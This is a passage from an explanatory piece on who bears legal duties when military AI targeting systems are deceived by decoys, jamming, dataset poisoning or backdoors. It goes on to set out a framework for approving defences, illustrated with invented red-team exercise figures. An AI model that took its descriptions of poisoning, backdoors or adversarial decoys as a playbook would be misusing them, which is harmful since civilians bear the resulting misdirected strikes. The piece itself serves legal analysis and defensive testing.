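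Both sides have duties to civilians. The side attacking with the AI system must check its targets, take feasible steps to limit harm to civilians, call off an attack that would cause excessive harm, and allow for deception it can foresee. The side deceiving the system must take constant care to spare civilians, distinguish them from military targets, and protect those under its control from the effects of attacks. A commander who puts a dummy gun beside an occupied farmhouse may breach these duties even though the dummy itself is lawful.

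If the deceived system then hits the farmhouse, the side that fired is normally responsible for the attack. The deceiver may also be responsible, or be responsible instead, depending on what it intended or could foresee. The *Oslo Manual* of 2020, a non-binding statement by legal experts, addresses this for hacked weapons, and Kwik adapts its approach to deceived AI.

| What the deceiver does | Who has an attacker's duties, *Oslo Manual* | Who has them, Kwik |
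|---|---|---|
| Makes the system strike a target the deceiver chose | Deceiver | Deceiver |
| Intends the system to hit civilians or fire indiscriminately | Deceiver | Deceiver |
| Foresees indiscriminate fire but doesn't intend it | User, though the deceiver may breach its duty of care | Deceiver |

Kwik gives the deceiver more responsibility in the last case because the user often can't detect the deception before the system fires, so only the deceiver can weigh the likely harm to civilians. His approach leaves a difficult question about how much the deceiver has to foresee. Kwik considers poisoning a dataset less likely to count as an attack than using a backdoor, because someone who poisons a dataset months in advance may have no idea where the model will be used, while someone using a backdoor chooses when to trigger it.

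Ukraine's jamming over Kyiv may send Russian drones into places nobody chose. Military lawyer William Boothby distinguishes taking control of a weapon from a "parry", which turns it away from its intended target without choosing a new one. If jamming is a parry, Russia remains the attacker, but Ukraine still has to take care where it sends the drones.

One side's violation doesn't release the other from its duties. A user who knows that an opponent hides behind civilians must still protect them, and can't blame every mistake on the deception. Test results therefore carry some legal weight. If testing has shown that a certain decoy makes the system fire on farm vehicles, commanders would struggle to claim that the next such strike was unforeseeable. Skipping the test doesn't remove legal responsibility, because states that have joined the protocol must review new weapons, and attackers must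 take all feasible precautions. Criminal guilt is a separate matter and generally requires proof of what a particular person knew or intended.

### Four questions before approval

An assessor should approve a defence for a particular use rather than in general. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) points out that we can rarely judge from a military system alone whether its use is acceptable, because so much depends on the context and the limits on its use. For example, a detector suitable for counting trucks at a border may be unfit to choose targets near a market.

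For each use, the assessor should ask:

- Does the defence still work once the opponent knows about it?
- Who can inspect it?
- Who can stop it, and how much time do they have?
- What happens when it fails?

Suppose a brigade uses drones to find enemy vehicles on a stretch of road, and its opponent has started setting out decoys. An officer now looks at each flagged picture for a few seconds before the guns fire. The brigade is considering three defences. It could buy a *secret model* that only the supplier may examine and keep the officer's quick look. It could switch to *automatic engagement*, so that the guns fire before real vehicles can leave. Or it could add a *cross-check*, in which an analyst spends four minutes comparing each flag with a second sensor and earlier pictures.

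The assessor arranges a simulated-fire exercise with 20 enemy vehicles, 40 decoys and 10 civilian vehicles. A red team designs the decoys, with no knowledge of the defence in the first row and with full knowledge and time to adapt in the others. All the results are invented.

| Defence | Enemy vehicles fired on | Decoys fired on | Civilian vehicles fired on | Share of targets that were enemy vehicles |
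|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret model, still secret | 17 | 6 | 1 | 71% |
| Secret model, known to the red team | 12 | 30 | 4 | 26% |
| Automatic engagement, known | 19 | 34 | 5 | 33% |
| Cross-check, known | 13 | 8 | 1 | 59% |

The secret model looks best until the red team learns how it works. If a supplier showed the brigade only the first row, the figures would be accurate but a poor basis for a decision. Automatic engagement fires on the most enemy vehicles, six more than the cross-check, but it also fires on 26 more decoys and four more civilian vehicles.

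| Question | Secret model | Automatic engagement | Cross-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it hold once known? | No | Only as well as the detector | Mostly, because a decoy must also pass the second sensor |
| Who can inspect it? | The supplier | The brigade, if it can see the model and the firing rules | The brigade, from the analysts' records |
| Who can stop it? | The officer, with little independent information | A supervisor, with seconds to act | The analyst or the officer, before each shot |
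| What happens when it fails? | The officer approves false targets without knowing that anything has changed | The guns keep firing at false targets | Flags pile up and real vehicles escape |

For this road, the assessor should choose the cross-check. The brigade loses some targets, but its mistakes are mostly missed chances to fire, and it can usually try again. The choice might differ for a ship under missile attack on an empty sea, where few civilians are at risk and the ship could be lost during a four-minute check. The brigade can also keep the details of its detector from the enemy while using the cross-check, as long as a cleared auditor can examine the detector in confidence.

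The cross-check still needs a plan for overload. Five analysts can check 75 flags an hour. If the opponent doubles the decoys to 80, the system could produce up to 110 flags, leaving 35 unchecked. The approval should require unchecked flags to expire without a shot. It should also name the officer who can suspend the system, and require a new test whenever the supplier retrains the detector or the brigade captures a new type of decoy. If the analysts later cut the check from four minutes to one to keep up, the brigade will be using an untested defence that needs a new approval.
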